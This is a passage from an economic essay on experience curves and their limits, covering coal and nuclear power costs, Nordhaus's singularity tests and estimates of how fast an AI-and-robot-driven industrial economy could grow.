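A technology's potential for improvement can be finite and still be large. Young's 1991 working paper of the same title cites a study of petroleum refining by Enos, in which new processes cut costs by 1.5% a year while firms were introducing them and by 4.5% a year afterwards. It also gives upstream freight rates between New Orleans and Louisville. In constant dollars, the rate for 100 pounds fell from $3.12 in 1815 to $2.00 in 1820, as steamboats came into use, and to $0.28 by 1860, after many small changes, mostly to hulls. Improving the steamboat lowered the rate far more than introducing it had, but the average annual decline slowed from about 8.5% in the first five years to a little under 5% over the next forty.

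In the model, growth in general need not slow, because a constant number of researchers produces a steady flow of inventions, and each one gives producers more to learn. Groth likewise argues that new products start on a new learning curve with a great deal still to discover. So an industry can progress steadily even as the curve for one product flattens. Growth slows if research stops being profitable or inventions become harder to find, and producing more of the old goods can't make up for that.

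### The part of cost that does not learn

A curve also flattens when costs that fall slowly or not at all, such as ore, fuel and land, become most of the total, as materials did in the earlier aircraft example. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, noted that slopes are fairly similar among operations with similar shares of labour but differ among other operations.

Suppose a unit costs $100. Of this, $80 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and the other $20, for materials and energy, never changes.

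| Doublings so far | Part that learns | Fixed part | Total cost | Fall in total at the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $20 | $100.00 | 16% |
| 5 | $26.21 | $20 | $46.21 | 11% |
| 10 | $8.59 | $20 | $28.59 | 6% |
| 20 | $0.92 | $20 | $20.92 | 0.9% |

The last column is 20% multiplied by the learning part's share of the total, so it shrinks as that share does. Cost first halves after 4.4 doublings, takes another eight to halve again, and never halves a third time. Most of this slowdown would not be visible in early data. Over the first five doublings, cost falls by an average of 14% per doubling. A straight line on logarithmic scales through the start and end of that period forecasts a cost of less than $5 after twenty doublings, compared with a true figure of about $21.

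Most inputs are less rigid than the $20 in this example, because engineers can find ways to use less of them. The history of coal power shows how large these reductions can be, and that they can run out. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour in American coal plants from 1882 to 2006. The cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, but by 2006 it had risen by 57%.

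The table divides both changes among their causes, in cents per kilowatt-hour at 2006 prices. Thermal efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity. The capacity factor is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year.

| Cause | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | −7.03 | −0.08 |
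| Construction cost | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
| Transport of coal | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Price of coal at the mine | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Energy content of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| Interest rate | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| **Total** | **−27.24** | **+1.76** |

More than half of the great fall came from thermal efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. The average reached 32 to 34% around 1960 and then stayed there. No one can repeat a tenfold improvement from that level. Typical modern designs have a thermodynamic limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave roughly 70% of that, or 32%. Even an average of 43% would lower fuel costs by only 23%. (European and Japanese plants did go on improving, so the American plateau was partly an economic choice: a more efficient plant saves fuel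 but costs more to build.)

With efficiency flat, fuel cost depends mainly on the price of coal, which has moved up and down for about 130 years without a clear trend. Statistical tests could not distinguish it from a random walk, a series in which each change is unpredictable. McNerney and colleagues therefore think that coal prices set a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised generating costs by 64%.

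The cost of building power plants, by contrast, fell for decades and then rose. Cost per kilowatt of capacity roughly doubled between 1970 and 1987, although the industry kept building plants and gaining experience. Pollution rules explain some of the increase. By one estimate, equipment that removes sulphur adds about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers add 6%. Plants also became smaller after 1970 and took longer to build, but the increase is still only partly understood. A cleaner plant is a different product, so its higher cost doesn't show that builders had become worse at their work.

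Solar panels have so far avoided this problem. They burn no fuel, and although a rise in the price of silicon made cells more expensive in 2005 and 2006, most of the cost of silicon comes from processing, which producers can learn to do more cheaply. Panels kept getting cheaper for decades, by about 20% per doubling of cumulative output according to Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?*. This is good evidence that not every technology reaches an early cost floor, but weaker evidence against Arrow and Young, since neither claims that progress must stop while firms keep investing and inventing. *Learning by Doing* (Thompson, 2010) concludes from the empirical literature that lasting productivity growth generally involves something other than passive learning.

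### Connected components

Improvement can become harder even when no part of the cost is fixed. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) show this in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* with a model in which engineers improve a product by trial and error. Each attempt assigns new random costs to a randomly chosen component and all the components it affects. The engineers keep the change only if the combined cost of these components falls.

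If a product has one component, and each attempt to improve it yields a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, the chance that an attempt lowers the cost equals the current cost. That chance falls from one in two at a cost of 0.5 to one in a hundred at a cost of 0.01. Each improvement halves the cost on average, but the next one takes longer to find. Cost therefore falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, which is an experience exponent of 1.

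Now suppose each component affects d components, including itself. An attempt has to lower the sum of d costs, and luck with one of them is rarely enough. If all the costs halve, the chance of a further improvement falls by a factor of 2^d, so the next halving takes 2^d times as many attempts. The general result is

a = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the example above. With γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% if components do not affect one another. It drops to 29% if each affects one other component, 21% if each affects two others and 7% if each affects nine. The total number of components makes no difference to the exponent.

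In real designs, some components have many connections and others have few. The cost of those with few connections falls quickly, so the slowest component to improve eventually makes up most of the total cost, much as materials did in the two-part example. In one of the paper's simulations, a single bottleneck lowers the long-run learning rate to 16%, from the 29% that the next-slowest component would allow. Costs also fall erratically, with long pauses between sudden drops.

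The model gives the pessimistic view only limited support. If attempts rise in step with production, it yields an ordinary experience curve, with costs that keep falling. It also assumes blind trial and error. McNerney and colleagues grant that an intelligent designer should do better, and a superhuman AI might do better still. They add that engineers could speed up improvement by redesigning a product to have fewer connections. They propose a test comparing the connections in real products with their learning rates, but do not carry it out.

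The model would predict slow learning for nuclear power stations, because a change to one safety system can force changes to pipes, concrete and controls. Their construction costs have often risen with experience. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, excluding interest during construction. American costs per kilowatt were several times higher for reactors completed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident than for those begun in the late 1960s. In *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler found that costs also rose in France, even though one state-owned utility built standardised reactors in series.

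People disagree about why reactor costs rose. Many blame safety regulation, which became stricter and sometimes changed while plants were under construction. Grubler puts more weight on the complexity of the technology. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) traces American costs to individual parts of the plant. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. These causes overlap, because new rules also create work for supervisors. But Lovering and colleagues report that costs fell in South Korea, so reactor costs do not always rise.

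Long gaps between orders may also have hurt, because experience can fade. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that a model in which experience depreciates fitted the costs of a commercial aircraft maker well, and that these costs did not simply decline with cumulative production. Forgetting limits experience even when production never stops. If a firm with constant output loses a fifth of its experience every year, its stock of experience can't grow beyond five years' output, and its costs level off.

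### Ford's Model T

When an experience curve flattens, a company can try to start a new one. Ford's experience in the 1920s suggests that success on the old curve can make this harder. In *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974), William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne found that the price of the Model T followed an experience curve with a learning rate of about 15%. Ford achieved this by barely changing the car, buying machines that could do only one job, and making more of its own parts and materials. By the early 1920s, it was selling about half of all cars in the United States.

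Buyers then came to prefer closed, more comfortable cars, which General Motors offered and updated regularly. Ford's factories suited one design, and the company had neglected the skills it needed to develop another. In 1927 it ended production of the Model T and shut down for months to prepare for its successor, the Model A. Abernathy and Wayne concluded that the pursuit of lower cost had weakened Ford's ability to change its product. In their view, cost reduction competes with product innovation because it favours specialised equipment and a fixed design.

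Jovanovic and Nyarko, in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, describe a similar trap in a formal model. Learning has a limit on each technology, so long-run growth requires repeated switches to better ones. But a producer who switches loses some of the expertise gained with the old technology, and this loss may be enough to prevent the switch. Suppose a firm makes its old product for $40 a unit, and a replacement would start at $60 and fall by 20% per doubling to a limit of $20. The replacement would take about two doublings to become cheaper, and until then each unit would cost more than the old product. A firm that needs profits soon may never begin, although the new product would eventually cost half as much.

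The trap is worse for a firm than for its industry. General Motors had less invested in the old design and could sell buyers closed cars while Ford was still making the Model T. But Ford's later models performed better and cost more, according to the study of coal power, so cost per car did not simply resume its fall. The study warns that an extrapolation may hold only while a product has to meet the same requirements. Some of the progress went into better cars, which a curve of cost per car does not measure.

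## The view that progress stays exponential

Computers, solar panels and many more ordinary products have become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage a year for decades, although Ford's Model T ran out of improvements. On one view, this steady decline is the normal pattern, because the feedback between cheaper products and larger markets is too weak to make the percentage rise.

### Sahal's identity

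An experience curve produces a steady yearly fall in cost whenever cumulative output grows by a steady percentage. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the argument also works in reverse. Suppose cost falls at a rate m a year while cumulative output grows at a rate g:

c = c0 × e^(−mt)

N = N0 × e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(N/N0)/g. Putting this into the first gives

c = c0 × (N/N0)^(−m/g)

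This is an experience curve with exponent a = m/g. Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law then describe the same history, and m = ag converts between them.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) gives a doubling time of roughly three years for solar panel production. With a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 20% every three years, or 7.2% a year, and halves every 9.3 years. If output doubled only every six years, cost would fall by 3.7% a year at the same learning rate. BCG used the same arithmetic in its 1968 essay.

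Now suppose that panels get 7.2% cheaper every year for reasons that have nothing to do with production. Anyone who plots the panels' cost against cumulative output will still find a learning rate of 20%. If output had doubled every year and a half, the same plot would show a learning rate of 10.6%. So when output grows exponentially, a good fit to an experience curve is no evidence that experience lowers cost.

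Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. They used cost and production series of 10 to 39 years and estimated a, m and g separately for each technology. The measured exponents lay close to m/g, as Sahal's identity requires. In forecasting tests, the two laws did almost equally well. Computers were unusual only in how fast they improved. Beer and offshore gas pipelines followed the same kind of curve more slowly.

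The sample is probably biased toward the exponential view. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but included only products with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures. Products that fail or decline seldom have such records, and few technologies in the database ever had a large drop in annual production.

An exponential can also fit a whole series reasonably well while the trend slows. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) fitted both laws to the working lives of spacecraft sent to explore the Moon, planets and other bodies. The two laws had nearly identical errors, and the exponential gave a doubling time of seven years. But most of the improvement came before the 1990s, and the doubling time for NASA's missions since then is 17 years.

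### Why output grows exponentially

The earlier result for growing budgets explains why exponentials are so common. Spending that grows by a steady percentage is enough to produce them at any experience exponent between 0 and 1. Populations and incomes have grown by fairly steady percentages for a long time, so it is natural to start by assuming that spending does too.

Fast exponential progress requires more than that. For solar panels, output growth of 23% a year (a doubling every three years, continuously compounded) and an exponent of 0.32 imply that spending grows at about 16% a year. Spending on a product can't outgrow the economy forever. If spending on panels eventually slowed to match an economy growing at 3% a year, their cost would fall by 1.4% a year. Progress would still be exponential, but at about a fifth of the earlier pace.

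Chipmakers have had to raise their spending in a similar way. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. The paper also describes the long exponential in computing as the sum of many S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures, and by then another has begun to improve.

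Buyers still have to want the improvement. *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, a 2014 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that exponential progress would be easiest to sustain if people always wanted, say, three times what they had. Its author doubts that they do. In 2005 the author paid about $50 for a 128-megabyte flash drive and often came close to filling it. In 2012, two 32-gigabyte drives cost $32 in total. The price per gigabyte had fallen nearly 800-fold, and the author no longer felt much need for more. The best reply, which the essay also gives, is that a new use can revive demand, as video did for storage, but progress in one technology then depends on progress in several others.

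### Do feedback loops produce singularities?

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who trained as a mathematician, argues more generally in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that positive feedback produces exponentials, sometimes very steep ones, but never a singularity. He writes that even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the explosion.

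The uranium example is right, but it is a special case. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases about the same number of neutrons, and each neutron takes about the same time to reach the next atom, however many are already in flight. Doubling the number of neutrons therefore doubles the rate at which their number grows, which is the equation X' = gX^φ with φ = 1. Reinvested output grows this way only if new units don't also make later ones cheaper.

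Hall's own account of intelligent machines includes such savings. He describes an AI that can build its successor more quickly, more easily or with fewer resources than people needed to build it, with later versions continuing the pattern. If each version takes less time than the last and improves by the same factor, the doubling times shrink, so progress accelerates and can lead to a singularity.

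Hall's argument is stronger as a claim about physical processes. With a floor under costs, growth in the earlier reinvestment model accelerated for a period and then became exponential, instead of reaching a singularity.

Hall's forecast has the same shape. He starts from the economist Robin Hanson's finding that the growth rate of the world economy jumped about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. If the next jump were as large, the economy would double in between a week and a month. Hall objects that a series of equally large jumps leads to a mathematical singularity. He assumes instead that each jump is about a quarter the size of the one before, so the next is 15-fold and the doubling time drops from 15 years to one.

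This is circular as an argument for exponential growth, because Hall chose a shrinking series in order to avoid a singularity. He also notes that a doubling time of one year is close to that of computing, and admits he is guessing. Although Hall is the main example of someone who thinks feedback produces only exponential growth, he expects the economy's growth rate to rise from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100% before it becomes steady again. He expects this rise to take about a decade, some time between the 2020s and the 2040s.

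### Faster-than-exponential trends in information technology

Computing has the longest record of rapid improvement. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell at an average rate of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. This must be a continuously compounded rate, which means that cost fell by about 41% from one year to the next and halved every 16 months. If cost had fallen by 53% from one year to the next, it would have dropped by more than 23 powers of ten over the period, but Nordhaus's whole chart, which goes back to the nineteenth century, spans only sixteen.

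Nordhaus had earlier found a major break in the trend of computer speeds around the Second World War, so one exponential doesn't describe the whole history of computing. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) asked whether a single exponential also fails to describe information technology more widely.

Nagy and colleagues used data that Koh and Magee had gathered on the storage, transmission and processing of information. The data form six series, with one for raw performance and one for performance at a given cost in each of the three areas. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The processing series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-breaking machines, so that gaps in the data on ordinary ones would not matter.

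Koh and Magee had fitted exponentials. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve for performance y,

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where α and β set its level and speed and λ sets its shape. Differentiating it gives y' = βy^(1−λ). This is the general growth equation again, with φ = 1 − λ. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, φ is above 1 and performance reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimates of λ were negative for all six series, by a statistically significant amount.

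On this curve the doubling time falls by a constant 0.693 × |λ| years each year. If λ were −0.1, for example, a technology that doubled every 10 years in 1900 would double every 6.5 years in 1950 and every 3.1 years in 2000, and the doubling time would reach zero in 2044. Nagy and colleagues calculated such dates for their six series but found them far too uncertain to be useful.

They also tried two other accelerating curves. To compare them they used a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

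| Curve | Doubling time | Singularity? | How well it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | No | Rejected for all six series |
| Power function | Falls in a straight line to zero | Yes | Better than the exponential for all six |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | Changes once | No | Better score than the power function for five of six |
| Double exponential | Falls by a constant percentage a year | No | Worse score than the power function for four of six |

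The differences among the three accelerating curves were too small to show which was best. Nagy and colleagues distrust the two joined exponentials, despite their good scores, because a model that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to rule out others. They also warn that all these curves were fitted to past data and may forecast badly. The study does establish that a single exponential describes these technologies poorly over a century or more, though it may still be a good approximation over a few decades.

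The experience curve could explain the acceleration if production grew faster than exponentially. At a fixed learning rate of 20%, the time it takes cost to halve can fall from ten years to about three only if the time it takes output to double falls from 3.2 years to one. The 2011 study did not compare its trends with production, so this explanation remains a conjecture. In the 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues took the acceleration as a hint that Wright's law may forecast better than Moore's over long periods, since Moore's law allows cost to fall only at a constant yearly rate. Even if the explanation is right, the acceleration in production would still need explaining.

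An appendix to the 2011 study explains the acceleration without reference to production. Each record-breaking innovation requires many steps and arrives when the slowest is complete. If every step must be finished by some final date, performance follows the curve with a negative λ. But that date is the singularity, so the explanation assumes what most needs explaining.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

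Kurzweil proposed the double exponential for computing power in 2001. For example, if a quantity grows by 10% a year and that rate doubles every 50 years, it will be growing by 40% a year after a century.

Kurzweil expects exponential progress to last because new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones. He has named three-dimensional chips, DNA computing and quantum computing as possible successors to current chips. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the technology investor Steve Jurvetson points out a feedback effect, in which engineers use today's computers to design and manufacture better ones.

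Jurvetson also observes that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. If so, the pace of progress hardly depends on how much people produce or spend, and the feedback loop through cheaper products and larger markets can't have been important. But his observation fits badly with the break that Nordhaus found around the Second World War. *The real cost of sequencing* mentions that chipmakers used Moore's law to plan their research, so they were working to meet the trend, which helps explain why it was steady in later decades.

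The data do not particularly support the double exponential. It came third in the comparison by Nagy and colleagues, though so narrowly that they did not rule it out. They also point out that some of Kurzweil's equations can have solutions that reach infinity at a finite date, and that he set these aside in favour of the double exponential. Sandberg's objection that a richer economy would buy more computing also suggests solutions of this kind.

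Progress in chips has slowed by one measure. The number of components on a chip doubled every year at first, then every 18 months, then every two years, according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*. The six longer series could still accelerate, because they cover several generations of technology and measure speed, storage and transmission instead of component counts.

The economy as a whole has not kept pace with computing either. In a 2024 book quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s. He called this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade.

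### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus thinks limited substitution explains the mystery. Cheap computing speeds up the whole economy only if people can substitute it for other things, and it can't replace food. In his 2015 paper, he works out two ways substitution could raise growth, through what consumers buy and through how firms produce, and looks for signs of each in American data.

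Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in computing and not at all in handicrafts, so computing keeps getting relatively cheaper. If consumers buy over 1% more computing relative to handicrafts for each 1% fall in its relative price, computing's share of spending rises. If they buy 1.25% more, the share grows by 2.5% a year. Starting from 2%, it reaches about 2.6% after a decade, close to what happened to computers in the United States after 2000. As the share rises, overall growth slowly increases, but it can never exceed computing's 10%. If consumers buy less than 1% more, spending shifts toward handicrafts and overall growth slows, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

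For the test, Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across as many as 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share. His pooled estimate corresponds to a price elasticity of about 0.8, and his estimate for 1990 to 2013 alone to about 1.2. Neither figure comes close to the 3.1 that demand alone would need to make growth accelerate at a learning rate of 20%. (Both are averages. Spending on information technology did take a rising share.)

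In the second mechanism, firms produce output by combining labour with information capital (computers and software), whose productivity grows at a constant rate h. If firms can't easily replace labour with capital, labour limits growth. In an intermediate case, growth is steady. If replacement is easy, capital eventually earns nearly all income, and output becomes proportional to the amount of capital times its productivity. Since people invest a constant share of output in new capital, the growth rate of capital then rises exponentially.

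This is a double exponential. Nordhaus calls its growth unbounded, but output remains finite at every date. He dates the singularity from when growth exceeds 20% a year. He simulated the model with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the pace of innovation never changes.

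Nordhaus assumes that technology improves as a function of time, as Moore's law does. If each addition to capital also made the next one cheaper, as on an experience curve, the economy in his model would reach a mathematical singularity. Because it leaves out this effect, his model is a cautious version of the accelerating view.

The table gives his seven tests. Unless it states otherwise, the figures are average yearly changes for the United States.

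| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward fast-improving products | A slight shift the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Average of 1.3% in 1949–2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | Falls of 1.4% in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
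| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | Falls of 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% in the same periods | Negative |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | 1.8% in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative. For the two positive ones, Nordhaus extended the trends to a capital share of 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century. He adds that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or poor measurement.

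Nordhaus (2021), the published article of the same title, dropped the tests on wages and the prices of capital goods, and added tests of how easily capital replaces labour and of unmeasured gains in productivity. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were too close to 1 to show whether growth should eventually accelerate. The two rising shares were again the only positive signs, and a singularity still seemed a century or more away.

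Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces, so they might hide an acceleration. In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus replies that businesses buy about 77% of information technology, and that any benefit to them should show up in the output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5% of the economy. If official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper bound, they would understate total growth by 0.25 points. (The paper prints 0.025, apparently a slip.) That error could explain part of a slowdown in productivity, but it could not conceal explosive growth.

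Nordhaus doesn't rely on physical limits, because he argues that the resources needed per unit of output can in principle fall as fast as output rises. Energy use need not rule out rapid growth, for example. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, while a desktop computer of 2015 used about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second.

### The tests in 2026

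Nordhaus's data end before the recent AI boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a version of his tests every month, using 12 US indicators. In July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall.

The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, nearly the same pair as those that passed in 2015. The mild indicators included real interest rates and electricity generation. Growth in output and productivity, which would show an acceleration most directly, was neutral.

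The lab calls the evidence from an indicator "strong" if the latest value is in the top 5% of what would be expected from random variation around the level its trend had reached in 2010. A share that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually qualify. The lab chose this rule on purpose, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence, but a strong rating doesn't mean that AI has changed the trend.

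The lab also dropped one of the tests that Nordhaus's data had failed, in which he expected capital to grow faster than output. The lab points out that if machines do most of the work and keep improving, each unit of capital should eventually produce more, so the ratio of capital to output might fall. That weakens this negative result, but not his negative results on productivity and wages.

Recent productivity figures have given optimists some encouragement. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks firms that spent years investing in AI are starting to see results, but wants several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington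 think tank CSIS, warns against building policy on such figures. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included a gain from AI in its main productivity forecast for the first time.

A single year at 2.7% is far below 20%, and is as consistent with a return to healthy exponential growth as with the start of an acceleration. National statistics also cannot rule out an acceleration that has only just begun. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year from the start, but growth takes about seven decades to become explosive because labour still does much of the work in the early years. Most of the evidence for steady growth comes from economies where labour still does much of the work.

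## The view that progress accelerates once output is reinvested

In modern economies, reinvestment alone doesn't make growth accelerate, because machines need workers. If machines could do all the work of making more machines, this limit would disappear. Any positive learning rate would then be enough for growth to accelerate under full reinvestment. Solar panels, for example, have a learning rate of about 20%.

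Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) makes this case. Forethought researches the effects of advanced AI and calls the paper a rough research note. The paper assumes AI that can do human cognitive work and control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and it predicts three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, much smaller machines, some working at the scale of atoms, copy themselves even faster.

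Directing human workers produces only a one-time gain, since people can work only so efficiently. The feedback loop begins with the robots. Forethought uses "robots" as shorthand for a whole set of factories, vehicles and machine tools that can together make all their own parts, and doesn't expect any single robot to build a copy of itself.

### How quickly robots could double

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. One is to compare American manufacturing's output with the equipment it uses. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, but $2.6 billion would be about $8 per American.) If all that output were new equipment, the sector would double its capital in 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years.

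This gives a payback time of 2.1 years, which Forethought treats as a doubling time of about two years. The doubling time is shorter because new equipment can start producing before the payback period ends. With continuous reinvestment it is 2.1 × ln 2, or 1.4 years, and wear of 8% a year would lengthen it to 1.7. (The summary table also inverts both of Forethought's formulas, dividing yearly earnings by cost.) Forethought then allows for labour costs, factories that run day and night, and AI managers who might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settles on a year or less. The allowance for AI managers is a guess, and the estimate would be nearer two years without it.

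The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought thinks a doubling time of five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If owners normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling the number of robots in one year would raise that charge tenfold. Forethought judges a doubling time of two years to be feasible, because robots would produce six times as much value as in five months while the factory charge rose only fivefold. Two years is 4.8 times five months, not six, so the robots would fall just short of breaking even if the factory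 charge were their whole cost. If it were 30% of the cost, they would break even in about 1.3 years, so the error has little effect on the conclusion. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings Forethought's estimate back down to about a year.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The main text gives "a year" and the appendix ends with "a few years", while the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Both methods assume that owners reinvest everything. Forethought acknowledged in the comments under *The Industrial Explosion* that people reinvest only about 20% of output today, and that each doubling would take five times as long at this share.

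### Why the doublings would get shorter

If technology never improved, a robot stock that doubled in a year would keep doubling every year. The experience curve makes growth accelerate, because each halving of the cost of robots doubles the growth rate. Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so it used curves from other industries and expects the cost of robots to halve after one to five doublings of the stock, a learning rate of between 50% and 13%.

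The table starts from a doubling time of one year and applies the reinvestment formula.

| Doublings that halve cost | Learning rate | Years until robots double in a week | Growth in robots by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 52-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 4.8 | 140,000-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 7.6 | 380-million-fold |

Forethought doesn't expect growth to become infinite. It looks to biology for a limit on how fast self-copying machines could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Forethought at first called a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as cheetahs don't set a speed limit for robots. Forethought agreed that the bound could be wrong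 in either direction. Machines might outdo evolution, but fruit flies can't rebuild an economy, and machines that can might double more slowly.

The comparison with fruit flies shows that complicated things can copy themselves in days. It is weaker evidence about industry, because a fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot economy has to start from ore and sunlight.

Robots might also fill the Earth before they became this fast. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 10^14 humanoid robots at 100 watts each. People have made fewer than 100,000 so far, so their number could grow a billionfold. If cost halves with every three doublings of cumulative output, the doubling time would fall a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours. If cost takes five doublings to halve, the doubling time would fall to about six days.

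This calculation is too favourable because it uses the growth in the number of robots to estimate how far the cost of everything that makes them would fall. A billionfold increase is possible for humanoids because they are a new product, but steel mills and power stations are already widespread. People already use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth, so using 5% would be a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. If all the equipment in the economy got cheaper over those nine doublings, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks if cost halves every three doublings, and to three and a half months if it halves every five. Growth would still become three to eight times faster, but the economy would not double in days. Forethought warns that a type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back growth, but leaves this out of its figures.

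### Binder's input-output estimates

In the four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow. He combines US government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann first worked out how to calculate this rate.

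A made-up economy with two sectors, machines and energy, shows the method. To make $100 of machines a year, factories need $100 of machines and $20 of energy. Power plants need another $40 of machines to supply that energy, so the economy holds $140 of machines in total. If a tenth of them wear out each year, replacements take $14 of the $100 produced, which leaves $86 for expansion. The stock grows by 86/140, or 61% a year, and doubles every 1.1 years.

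This rate requires the right mix, with $40 in power plants for every $100 in factories. Any other mix leaves some equipment idle. With 398 sectors, what remains of each product after supplying other industries and replacing wear must equal g times the amount of it in use as capital, where g is the growth rate. In matrix form,

(I − A − D)x = gKx

Here x lists the output of every sector, and I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. A holds the inputs each sector uses up, D the replacements for wear, and K the capital each sector needs. Solving the equation gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

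For the United States, with free labour and plants running as they do now, Binder also gets a growth rate of 61% a year. The next table shows how the rate changes when plants run longer hours and he adds more realistic assumptions one at a time. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Wartime-style shifts: growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Every hour of the week: growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
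|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 85% | 0.8 | 138% | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 79% | 0.9 | 126% | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 70% | 1.0 | 120% | 0.6 |
| Construction takes time | 59% | 1.2 | 95% | 0.7 |
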